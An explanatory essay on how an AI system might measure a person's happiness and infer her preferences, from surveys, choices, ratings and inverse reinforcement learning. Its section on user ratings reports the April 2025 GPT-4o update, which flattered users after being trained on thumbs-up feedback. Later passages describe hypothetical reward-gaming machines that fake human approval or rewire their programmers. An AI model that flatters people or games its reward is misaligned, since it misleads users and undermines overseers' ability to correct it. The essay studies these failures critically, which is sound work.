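The designer also has to decide when to ask. Some economists use the term *experienced utility* for the flow of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, or for its total over a period. To estimate it, the system could ask the daughter every hour how she feels and add up the answers. Or it could ask her in the evening how the day went, but that answer is a single judgement from memory, and she may not give every hour the same weight.

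Take two short Saturdays at the bakery, each four hours long. On the first she feels 7, 7, 7 and then 3, because a customer shouts at her just before closing. On the second she feels 4, 4, 4 and then 9, because an old friend turns up and buys all the remaining buns. Her hourly average is 6 on the first Saturday and 5.25 on the second, so the first was the better day to live through. But suppose that in the evening the last hour takes up half of her attention, and the other three share the rest. Then she remembers the first Saturday as

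½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5

and the second as

½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5.

The same two days come out in the opposite order, and she has reported every hour and both evenings honestly.

The system should aim for more Saturdays like the first if its goal is for her to enjoy her days, and more like the second if its goal is for her to look back on them fondly. A hedonist like Bentham would judge the days by how she felt hour by hour. But the daughter will probably decide about the bakery from memory, and being glad of one's past is worth something too. The conflict is only visible if both records cover the same days. A system that asks only in the evening would miss that she felt rather low for most of the second Saturday. Even the question about yesterday's happiness relies on memory, though a recent one.

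### What people choose

Because it is easy to say things, economists have often preferred to watch what people do. What people do is evidence about their happiness only if they choose what they think will make them happiest. If they do, we seem to learn more from the daughter giving up her Sundays to bake than from a number on a scale.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose the option they think would make them happier. They studied 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of Americans, and students at Cornell University. Participants considered imaginary decisions between two options, such as a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, or one that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows about six. Most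 participants said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier (or more satisfied, in some versions). On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

The mismatches weren't random. The table gives percentages for five of the students' decisions and leaves out people who expected no difference in happiness. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

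| First option or second option | Same answer to both questions | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the air fare | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| More sleep or more income | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Highly selective college or more sociable one | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62 | 35 | 3 |

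The choice in the last row is close to the daughter's. More than half of the students who thought they would be happier following their passion would still choose the practical career. If the daughter did the same and went back to the tax office, a system that inferred happiness from choices would conclude that the tax office makes her happier, even though she believes the opposite.

Only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret one. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against their family's, or against long-term goals such as a career. When the researchers asked the students to compare the options in eleven other respects, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped to predict their choices, but their own happiness was by far the best single predictor.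 A one-point rise in expected happiness was associated with a rise of 0.46 points in how strongly they favoured an option, compared with 0.12 points for purpose.

Asking both questions might create a gap, because people may assume that two questions call for different answers. The researchers therefore asked some people only one, and the average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who thought it happier shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. A more serious limitation is that the decisions were imaginary. But Benjamin and colleagues describe a later study of graduating medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training programmes. The students usually ranked first the programme where they expected to be happiest. There were again systematic exceptions, which factors such as prestige and career prospects helped to explain.

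Evidence about the value of money deserves particular suspicion. In all seven of the imaginary decisions that offered more money at the expense of something else, people favored the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. So a system that learned about happiness from choices would probably overrate money, and the Cantril Ladder might have the same effect. If choices and the Ladder both favored money, that would be rather weak evidence that money was what the daughter needed.

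Choices can still be good evidence of what is best for someone. On a desire theory of well-being, a student who picks the practical career for her family's sake may be doing what is best for her, and the 2012 paper takes no position on whether her choice or her forecast is the better guide. But it is a mistake to treat her choice as a measure of her happiness, and to catch that mistake the system has to ask her about her happiness separately. It could also ask what she would *want* herself to choose, since people's answers to that question differed from what they said they would choose in 28% of cases. If she is wrong about what the bakery is like, as the young monk might be about life outside the monastery, her choice and her forecast will agree, and only her reports after she has tried it will show the error.

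### Ratings given to an AI system

Chatbot users constantly produce another kind of evidence by rating replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are plentiful and cost little to collect, and they concern the replies themselves, which the designer can change. In April 2025, however, such ratings contributed to a serious failure.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what the company thinks happened. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

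OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

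Changing how much user ratings count toward the reward can lead a model to learn flattery instead of honesty, even if nobody intends it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

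OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. The ratings are therefore a likely cause of the flattery, but this hasn't been proven, and they were certainly not the only cause.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. In hindsight, that response was weak evidence, because the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and a flattering model could do well on all of these. These measures tested whether the model pleased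 users, which OpenAI had already partly trained it to do.

OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating records how someone feels about a reply just after reading it. If the system tells the daughter that her sourdough is the best in the county and she should sign a ten-year lease, she may well give the reply a thumbs-up. Her opinion in the third year of the lease would be more useful, but nobody asks for it then.

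OpenAI said that it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to plan trials with volunteers in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates. It still called user feedback critical to its decisions, which seems reasonable, provided that something other than approval can overrule that feedback. In the bakery, the system could ask the daughter a month later whether its advice had helped. If her ratings on the day keep rising but her later answers don't improve, the system has learned to please her without helping her.

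### Using them together

People found each of these failures by comparing one kind of evidence with another. The designer should therefore collect at least two kinds and keep at least one out of the reward, so that training doesn't push the system to improve the measure used to check it. For the daughter, the best basis is probably narrow questions about her mood and satisfaction, asked both during the day and later. Her choices can then show where something besides happiness matters to her. Her face and her ratings are more useful for prompting questions than for judging how happy she is.

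A mismatch doesn't always mean that something has failed, though, because her mood and her life satisfaction can really differ.

| Evidence | What it measures | When it fails | How the failure shows in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | Outward signs of present feeling, more reliably for groups than for one person | She performs for others, hides what she feels, or has a feeling with no distinctive expression | Smiles follow the audience and not her own reports of her mood |
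| Self-reports | Her judgement of her mood or her life, as she understands the question | The wording brings wealth or status to mind, she has another period or other people in view, or her memory favours some hours over others | Similar groups give different answers to different wordings, or hourly and evening answers rank the same days differently |
| Choices | What she picks from the options she has, given what she believes | She gives up happiness for money, family or purpose, or wrongly predicts what an option will be like | She chooses one option and says another would make her happier, or her later reports contradict her forecast |
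| Ratings of an AI system | Her approval of a reply just after reading it | She prefers flattery, or the consequences arrive later | Ratings rise while expert testers object, or while her later judgements of the advice stay flat or fall |

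## Inferring what people mean from limited evidence

After six months of the bakery trial, the system will have a record of the daughter's smiles, answers and choices. More than one conclusion about what she means by happiness and what she wants will fit that record. Examples of happiness don't determine which new cases should count as happy, and a person's behaviour doesn't determine what she values. The problem with examples came up early, in an argument about Hibbard's own proposal.

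### Smiling people and smiley faces

Hibbard's 2001 plan was to train a system to recognise happiness and then hard-wire it into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, circulated a draft book chapter that used this plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a superintelligent machine with this reward might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

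Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that smiley faces wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicted itself, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

In his answer to Hibbard, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell smiling people from smiley faces. Any computer can tell two photos apart by comparing their pixels, but sorting photos into "counts as a smile" and "doesn't count" takes information that isn't in the photos. He illustrated this with two small made-up datasets. In the first, the machine's teachers give it three positive examples, all smiling people, and twelve negative ones: six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car. The second contains eighteen new things,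 including two smiling people, three smiley faces and some galaxies. We want the machine to pick out only the two people, but a rule that also picks out the three smiley faces fits the original fifteen examples equally well, however intelligent the machine is. Yudkowsky therefore wanted Hibbard to write that the machine would classify emotions in the same way humans do, rather than that it would "recognise" them as accurately as a human.

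(The rule "any human face" fits those fifteen examples too, since nobody in them is frowning. In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replaced the dogs with frowning faces. That rules out "any human face" but not "anything with the shape of a smile". One smiley face labelled negative would rule out that as well, and leave the designer to worry about mannequins.)

A few labelled examples fit many possible rules for what counts as happy. Suppose a machine describes everything by three yes-or-no features: whether it is alive, whether it is human-shaped and whether its mouth turns up. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of thing, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into happy and not happy. Labels for four of the eight kinds still leave 2⁴ = 16 rules that fit. Yudkowsky's example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high, for which there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways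 to sort them. Any learner therefore has to favour some rules over others before it sees any data. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias, and it may not match what the designer intended.

Testing the machine on new examples doesn't necessarily expose a mismatch. Yudkowsky tells a story about army researchers who trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classified another 100 photos perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. In both the training and test photos, all the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and all the empty forest on sunny ones, so the test didn't reveal that the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never traced the story to a source and it may not be true, but the mistake is realistic.

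By the time of the argument, Hibbard had moved to his 2004 scheme, in which the machine keeps learning from people's agreement how to recognise humans and their happiness. This is an improvement because people can correct the machine when an odd case turns up. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard's wording allows this because the agreement was to come from the humans the machine *currently recognises*. If it ever counted the speakers as human, their chirping would confirm the mistake.

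Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know its reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are fuzzy and it has to cut its calculations short. If the programmers told it that a plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip must be the result of an error, and it carried on anyway, it would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore doesn't believe an intelligent system could tolerate that contradiction. He also proposed code that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had objected to a version of this proposal, arguing that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking.

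That last question is fair, and a rule to ask first would help a lot if it worked. But Loosemore's argument about fallibility supports less than he thinks. A machine that miscalculates how many smiley faces a plan will produce has a reason to fix the error, because the error reduces its reward. If the programmers gave it the wrong goal, however, correcting the goal would reduce its reward. It may correctly infer that they meant something else and still have no reason to act on that, unless they designed it to pursue what they meant. Loosemore does sketch such a design, in which a great many weak constraints settle each decision together, so that no single definition of happiness can dominate. He cites the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples. They do show that a mind needn't take definitions literally, but they didn't get their goals by being shown labelled pictures.

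### What language models have changed

Present-day language models handle everyday concepts well. If you ask one whether a microscopic smiley face is happy, it will almost certainly answer no. It has learned from a huge amount of text in which people discuss real smiles, forced smiles and smiley badges, so it doesn't have to guess the concept from fifteen pictures. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky described the real problem as communication, because no set of training examples could fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good". Language models have made that problem look much smaller, and Hibbard's optimism about it now looks more justified.

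However, a system can represent a concept correctly without acting on it. The flattering version of GPT-4o could presumably have explained what flattery is and why it's bad for people, but it still flattered them.

A designer could try to connect the two by having a language model score how happy each plan would make people and using that score as the reward. The scores then have to be right for the plans that the trained system finds, which may be very unlike the ones people write about. Suppose the scores are excellent overall, but one plan in a million gets top marks it doesn't deserve. A system that considers a hundred plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan. A system that considers ten million will find about ten, and if it chooses the plan with the highest score, it may well choose one of those. The same language model may therefore stop being accurate enough as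 systems become stronger and consider more plans.

People themselves haven't settled some cases. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became a public dispute. A machine couldn't learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because the ancient Greeks never had to consider such a case. Similarly, a language model can draw on what people have written about happiness, but hardly anyone has had to decide whether a woman with permanently stimulated satisfaction centres is happy. If the model gives a confident answer, it must come partly from how the model generalises.

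### Working backwards from behaviour

Knowing what "happy" means in general still wouldn't tell the system what the daughter wants. One way to find out is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward that would make them act successfully. They looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour earns more than any alternative by a clear margin.

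Most later methods allow for some randomness instead. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the usual procedure. The system guesses how much weight someone puts on various things, predicts what they will do, and compares that with what they did. If it predicts that the daughter will see her friends three evenings a week and she sees them once, it lowers the weight on friends and tries again. It stops when the predicted totals match the real ones.

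The review also warns that factors the system left out can distort the reward it learns. If the daughter's friends have all taken evening jobs, a system that doesn't know this will conclude that she doesn't care much about them. Not knowing her beliefs causes the same problem. If she wrongly thinks her lease requires her to open on Sundays, the system may conclude that she loves Sunday trading. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the consequences of not knowing an agent's beliefs about the world. Different sets of beliefs can fit everything the agent has done so far but lead to different actions when circumstances change, as they would if the daughter reread her lease.

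Even a system with all the facts would find several sets of rewards that fit the daughter's behaviour. Suppose that baking gives her nothing and selling the bread gives her 10. She bakes every morning because she can't sell bread she hasn't baked. Now suppose that baking gives her 4, selling gives her 6, and throwing the bread away costs her 4. A full day is still worth 10 to her, and a day when she bakes and throws everything away is still worth 0. She would behave the same, so her behaviour can't show whether she enjoys baking. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result that, even when the system knows exactly how choices depend on rewards, reward can be moved from one step to another in this way without changing behaviour.

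Many different rewards can fit the same choices, so economists and computer scientists pick one by adding a convention, such as setting the reward of one particular action to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if people don't choose in the way the method assumes, the reward it picks may not be the one they have.

The system can learn more from a change of circumstances than from a convention. Suppose a friend offers the daughter ready-baked loaves that are no trouble to collect. If baking gives her nothing, she should be indifferent, since she gets 10 either way. If she enjoys baking, she'll turn the loaves down, because selling them would give her only 6. The system could also just ask her whether she likes baking.

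### How much she wants to open on Sundays

Suppose that each Sunday the daughter either opens the bakery or has lunch with her father. In 26 weeks she opens 19 times, or 73% of the time. A standard choice rule in preference learning turns this into a statement about utility:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = consistency × difference in utility,

where *p* is the probability that she opens and the logarithm is the natural one. Consistency measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and when it is very high she almost always picks the option with more utility, even if it's only slightly better.

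The log of 19/7 is almost exactly 1, so the two numbers on the right multiply to about 1. If consistency and the difference are both 1, she is a rather erratic person who cares a fair amount about opening. But consistency could also be 10 and the difference 0.1, in which case she is a careful person who hardly minds either way. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like an irrational one with a lot at stake. Twenty-six Sundays give only a rough estimate of the product. With 26,000 the estimate would be very good, but the system still couldn't work out how to split the product into consistency and difference.

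Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, states more generally that choices identify only the product of consistency and the scale of the reward, so it makes no sense to argue about the right consistency until someone has fixed the scale. For many purposes this is harmless. Both versions of the daughter prefer the opening to the lunch, so a system that only had to plan her Sundays could use either. The scale matters when someone weighs the strength of her preference against her father's disappointment, because a strength of 1 and a strength of 0.1 could lead to opposite decisions.

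A system can more easily learn how *one* person weighs different things against each other. Suppose she chooses between pairs of imaginary jobs. She picks the better job 73% of the time when the two differ only by a point of mood (log-odds of 1), and 95% of the time when they differ only by a point of life satisfaction (log-odds of about 3). Satisfaction therefore counts three times as much as mood in her choices, which gives mood a quarter of the weight. That is well below the two thirds at which the tax office would rank above the bakery in the earlier example. The system doesn't need to know how consistent her choices are, as long as they are equally consistent in both sets.

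*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves a result of this sort for language models that adapt to individual users. If the weights have to add up to 1, and the options vary enough to separate one consideration from another, a person's choices determine their weights. But making everyone's weights add up to 1 is a convention, and it can give someone who cares passionately about both mood and satisfaction the same weights as someone who cares mildly about both.

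### Values or mistakes?

The choice rule assumes that people make mistakes at random and pick the better option more often than not. Without this assumption, the system can't tell which option the daughter prefers. If she opens on all 26 Sundays, every explanation in the table fits.

| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Running the bakery | She picks the option she values most |
| Lunch with her father | She reliably picks the option she values *least* |
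| Nothing at all | She opens on Sundays regardless |
| Doing whatever she in fact does | She picks the option she values most |

People find the last three silly, but a system that prefers simpler explanations might not reject them in favour of the first, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her values, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Even if the observer can already predict everything she will do, *any* reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces what she actually does.

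An explanation counts as simpler if a shorter computer program can describe its reward and planner. Running any explanation of her behaviour, including the shortest, produces that behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn it into the reward "1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else". So this empty explanation is never much longer than the shortest one. A sensible explanation is probably a good deal longer, because it has to include the details of her biases. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they'll pay for things. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the reason. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they present this as a conjecture.

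A machine can explain a person's behaviour by her values and a planner that turns those values into actions. Provably, a sensible explanation of this kind still fits her behaviour if all her values are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever she values, because the two reversals cancel out. Written as a program, the reversed explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so preferring simpler explanations hardly helps the machine choose the sensible one. If it acted on the reversed one, it would work hard to give her everything she hates.

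There is a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is very short, but they would have to know the correct explanation already. The theorem also doesn't rule out making assumptions. People work out what their friends want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, if the daughter burns her hand on the oven, people assume she didn't want to.

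When a machine is learning preferences, it matters which explanation is right even if they all make the same predictions, because the machine will act for the daughter as well as predict her behavior, and the explanations in the table call for very different actions. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a pair of theories used only for prediction. No data will ever change their relative probability, but that doesn't matter in practice because both make the same predictions.

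*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends the problem to the comparisons used in preference learning. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal attention times the difference in utility, plus a default, which is a tendency to pick one option whatever its merits. When the daughter opened on 19 Sundays out of 26, her log-odds were 1. She might prefer opening by 1, with attention 1 and no default. Or she might prefer *lunch* by 2, with attention 1 and a habit of opening worth 3, since 1 × (−2) + 3 is also 1. More comparisons of the same kind can't tell us which explanation is right, and neither can a larger model or a prior (a starting guess about which rewards are likely) by itself. If defaults are zero, her choices show which option she prefers, but not by how much, because she may pay more attention to some choices than others.

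### Assuming how people go wrong

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a further assumption, usually about how people make mistakes. The standard choice rule assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as more is at stake. This works badly when people repeat the same mistake. If the daughter opens on all 26 Sundays out of habit and regrets it every time, the estimated preference for opening has no upper limit, because a larger difference in utility always fits her choices better.

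A designer can make the assumption more realistic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the choice rule but assumes less consistency in comparisons that are likely to be biased, so that they count for less in training. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models on people's comparisons.) The system could discount what the daughter chooses at the end of a fourteen-hour shift. But somebody has to decide which of her choices are biased, and they can't tell from her behaviour. If she is most honest with herself when she's tired, the system will discount the best evidence of what she means.

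*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still finding out what they like. It assumes that the total error in someone's estimates grows more slowly than the time they've been learning, so the average error shrinks towards zero. If the total after *T* days were √*T*, the average error would be 0.1 after 100 days and 0.01 after 10,000. The assumption seems reasonable for the daughter, who learns something about baking every morning, but it fails for the young monk, because nothing he does in the monastery will teach him what it's like to be a gardener.

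The choice rule can also go wrong when options resemble one another. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The rule treats them as eleven separate options and so gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. Suppose the daughter is torn between two careers and must choose between the tax office and ten nearly identical shops. She picks the tax office half the time and each shop 5% of the time. A system using the rule would conclude that she strongly prefers the tax office to any of the shops, with log-odds of about 2.3. Grouping similar options fixes this, provided the system groups them as she does.

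Researchers can also try to change how people answer instead of changing the rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways of getting people to state their preferences in the form that a given model assumes, which could make their answers easier to interpret. But the researchers had first taught their participants the correct reward function, so they knew what the answers should show. They also acknowledge that the participants may simply have learned more about that reward. Nobody can teach the daughter the correct reward function for her own life, and a system that trained her to give answers that fit its model might never learn about the parts of her life that don't fit it.

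### Adding evidence and asking questions

Payments can supply information that choices alone leave out. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a choice rule in which a person's consistency multiplies both the unknown cost of an option to them and the payment that comes with it. Because the payment is known, it can be used to measure the unknown cost. Suppose a street festival offers the daughter £20 to open on Sundays, and she goes from opening on 73% of Sundays to 88%. Her log-odds of opening rise from 1 to 2, so £20 adds as much as her original preference did, and that preference must be worth about £20 to her. If £2 had the same effect, her preference would be worth about £2.

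This assumes that her consistency doesn't change when money is involved. It also measures the strength of her preference in pounds, and people tend to overrate money when they make choices. A designer who wants to know about happiness might prefer a measure based on feelings.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) suggests how to build one. It deals with language models' replies, each of which has a value to people with an average and a spread. Comparisons between pairs of replies can't determine either. If the values follow a bell curve, both can be determined by adding two labels to each reply, one for whether it is better than a low standard and one for whether it is better than a high standard. The same idea would work for the daughter's days. Suppose 84% of them are better than a 5 and 16% are better than a 7. On a bell curve, that puts 5 one standard deviation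 below the average and 7 one standard deviation above it, so her average day is a 6 and the standard deviation is 1. This works only if she means the same thing by "a 5" in March as in August.

The system can also aim its questions at the explanations it hasn't been able to tell apart. To find out whether she opens on Sundays from habit or because she wants to, it can ask whether she wishes she'd had lunch with her father more often. It can distinguish between concepts of happiness she might hold by describing an unusual case and asking whether she would call the person happy.

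But her answers are behaviour too, so the theorem still applies. Someone determined to believe that she secretly hates the bakery can suppose that she also means the opposite of everything she says about it. The system has to assume that she mostly means what she says and has some idea what she wants. People rely on this mild assumption in every conversation, but it isn't always true. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order, so the system should vary the order of its questions as well as their wording.

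### Building values from partial preferences

Armstrong later proposed his own assumption, which he explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He thinks people's preferences are in the small mental models they use to think about situations. Someone going to the cinema may picture going alone or with a friend, and label going with the friend as better. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*, because it covers a tiny part of the world and doesn't depend on the rest. People can lie about what they want or act against it, but he thinks that what they picture as better is what they actually prefer at that moment.

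Using people's mental models avoids the impossibility result because that result is about behaviour, and mental models are inside the head. In the table of explanations, the daughter who loves the bakery and the daughter who would rather have lunch behave identically, but they picture different Sundays as better. Treating these pictures as her preferences is still an assumption. A desire theorist would find it attractive, but a hedonist would object that she can picture the bakery as better and be miserable there.

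The next step is to combine the partial preferences into a utility function. Suppose the daughter would rather talk to customers than to angry taxpayers, would rather see her friends on Saturdays than sleep, and wants to be the sort of person who makes things. By default, Armstrong adds up her preferences about the world. He treats her preferences about what sort of person to be as more fragile, and combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. Her views about her own preferences can override these defaults. For example, if she wishes she cared less about what her father thinks, the system can give that concern less weight.

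Some philosophers would have her revise her preferences until they all fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium. Armstrong is wary of this because very simple preferences fit together most easily, so she might get there by discarding things that matter to her. His own method keeps more of her preferences, but the designer has to make many decisions about how to weigh and combine them. Two designers who made different decisions could give the same daughter different utility functions. The method also needs access to her mental models. In practice that mostly means asking her, so the method has the same problems as others that rely on questions.

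Armstrong thinks that contradictory and changeable preferences are relatively easy to deal with, and that the hardest problem is preferences people don't have yet. His example is an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. People know what they think of tyranny and democracy, but this case has features of both, and many will have no settled view of it. The daughter would be in the same position if a supermarket chain offered to buy the bakery and pay her to be its public face, with no baking, because she has never considered anything like it. A system could still extend her existing preferences to produce an answer, but it would depend heavily on the designer's rules for extending them. Armstrong concludes that we should be cautious about futures so strange that our moral categories break down, because he thinks they are more likely to bring a large loss than a large gain.

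## Putting different people's happiness on one scale

In the forecasts for the father and daughter, she gains 4 points if she leaves for the bakery and he loses 3, so their combined total is higher if she leaves. But this assumes that his points and hers are worth the same. If each of his points is worth one and a half of hers, he loses the equivalent of 4.5 of her points, and the total is higher if she stays at the tax office.

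An *interpersonal comparison* is a claim that one person gains or loses more well-being than another. Anyone who adds up different people's happiness scores makes one, even if they leave the scores unadjusted. Finding the plan with the highest total requires only that one point mean the same amount of well-being for each person. If the father scored every plan 3 points higher, every total would rise by 3 and the same plan would win. To say which of them is *worse off*, the system would also need the same score to mean the same level of well-being for each person. Their choices can't show how many of one person's points equal one of the other's, because choices don't show how the strength of one person's desires compares with another's.

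### Can anyone compare two people's feelings?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that these comparisons have no scientific basis. If the father says he would suffer more than his daughter would gain, and she denies it, no observation can settle the matter, since neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins accepted that people compare each other's satisfactions all the time, but he thought they were relying on value judgements and that economists shouldn't present the results as science. According to *The comparability of subjective scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, economists then came to associate utility with preferences and more or less gave up measuring or comparing feelings until the 1970s.

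John Harsanyi, another economist, defended the comparisons in the 1950s. He thought we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. On this view, the father should imagine being someone who has wanted for years to get up at four and knead dough, rather than doing it with his own tastes, and ask whether that person's gain would exceed his own loss. Two people might imagine this differently, but Harsanyi held that human minds follow the same basic psychological laws, so people who knew enough about how the daughter came to be as she is should reach the same answer.

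Robbins could reply that nobody can check whether they have. That is true, but we also can't directly check that other people feel pain. We believe they do because they resemble us and behave as we do when we're in pain. Harsanyi extends this reasoning from whether people feel something to how much they feel. The extension is riskier, since two people can be alike enough to both feel grief without feeling it equally.

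Others hold that rough comparisons are good enough. Let *k* be the number of the daughter's points that one of her father's points is worth. Opening the bakery gives the larger total when 4 > 3*k*, or *k* < 1.33. If we know only that *k* is between 0.5 and 2, we can't say which plan is better. But if the father stood to lose only 1 point, opening the bakery would give the larger total for any *k* below 4, and we wouldn't need the exact value. An AI system could act on the comparison when every reasonable *k* gives the same answer, and tell people when the answer depends on *k*. It would still need a reason to rule out a *k* of 10, and the obvious place to look for one is the large body of data on how people rate their own happiness.

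### Half very happy, half not too happy

Before comparing people's happiness, researchers have to decide what value to give each answer on a scale. Suppose a survey scores "not too happy" as 1, "pretty happy" as 2 and "very happy" as 3. A town where half the people answer 1 and half answer 3 has the same average, 2, as a town where everybody answers 2.

But the numbers only give the order of the answers, so the ranking of the two towns can change even when nobody changes their answer. If the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as big as the step below it, the answers should count as 1, 2 and 4, and the divided town has the higher average, 2.5 to 2. If the upper step is only half as big as the lower one, the answers should count as 1, 2 and 2.5, and the divided town has the lower average, 1.75 to 2.

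In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this problem affects nearly everything economists have concluded from such surveys. It can arise even when the choice of numbers seems not to matter. Suppose half the people in a third town answer 2 and half answer 3. Any coding that keeps the answers in order ranks this town above the one where everybody answers 2. But each answer covers a range of feelings. If "pretty happy" covers everything from 0 to 1 on some underlying scale, the third town's people might be at 0.1 and 1.1, which averages 0.6, while everyone in the other town is at 0.9, so the town with the lower answers would be happier on average.

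This can be ruled out without assumptions about how happiness is distributed only if nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer and nobody in the other group chooses the highest. The share of the happier group choosing the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of the other group choosing the middle one. Bond and Lang (2018) retested nine well-known findings in an online appendix, and none met these conditions.

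Researchers usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. This gives a definite ranking of the groups, but some recoding of the scale can reverse it unless both groups have exactly the same spread. The choice of coding matters for the Easterlin paradox, the observation that people don't seem to get happier as their country gets richer. In American data from 1973 to 2006, Bond and Lang found that average happiness was slightly lower when national income was higher, and the spread was smaller too. A smaller spread means fewer people who are very unhappy. If the coding makes differences at the bottom of the scale large enough compared with those at the top, the richer years come out happier on average. Making this reversed relationship statistically significant requires stretching the bottom of the scale considerably more. An AI system deciding whether economic growth makes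 Americans happier could therefore get either answer, depending on how its designer coded the survey responses.

### How much stretching is plausible?

One way to avoid the problem is to compare medians, since changing the numbers assigned to the answers can't change which group's median person gave the higher answer. But a median doesn't show the size of gains and losses. If a policy makes 51 people in a hundred slightly happier and the other 49 miserable, the median may well go up. Another proposal is to measure how long people take to answer. People close to the border between two answers tend to hesitate, so response times help show where people are within an answer such as "pretty happy".

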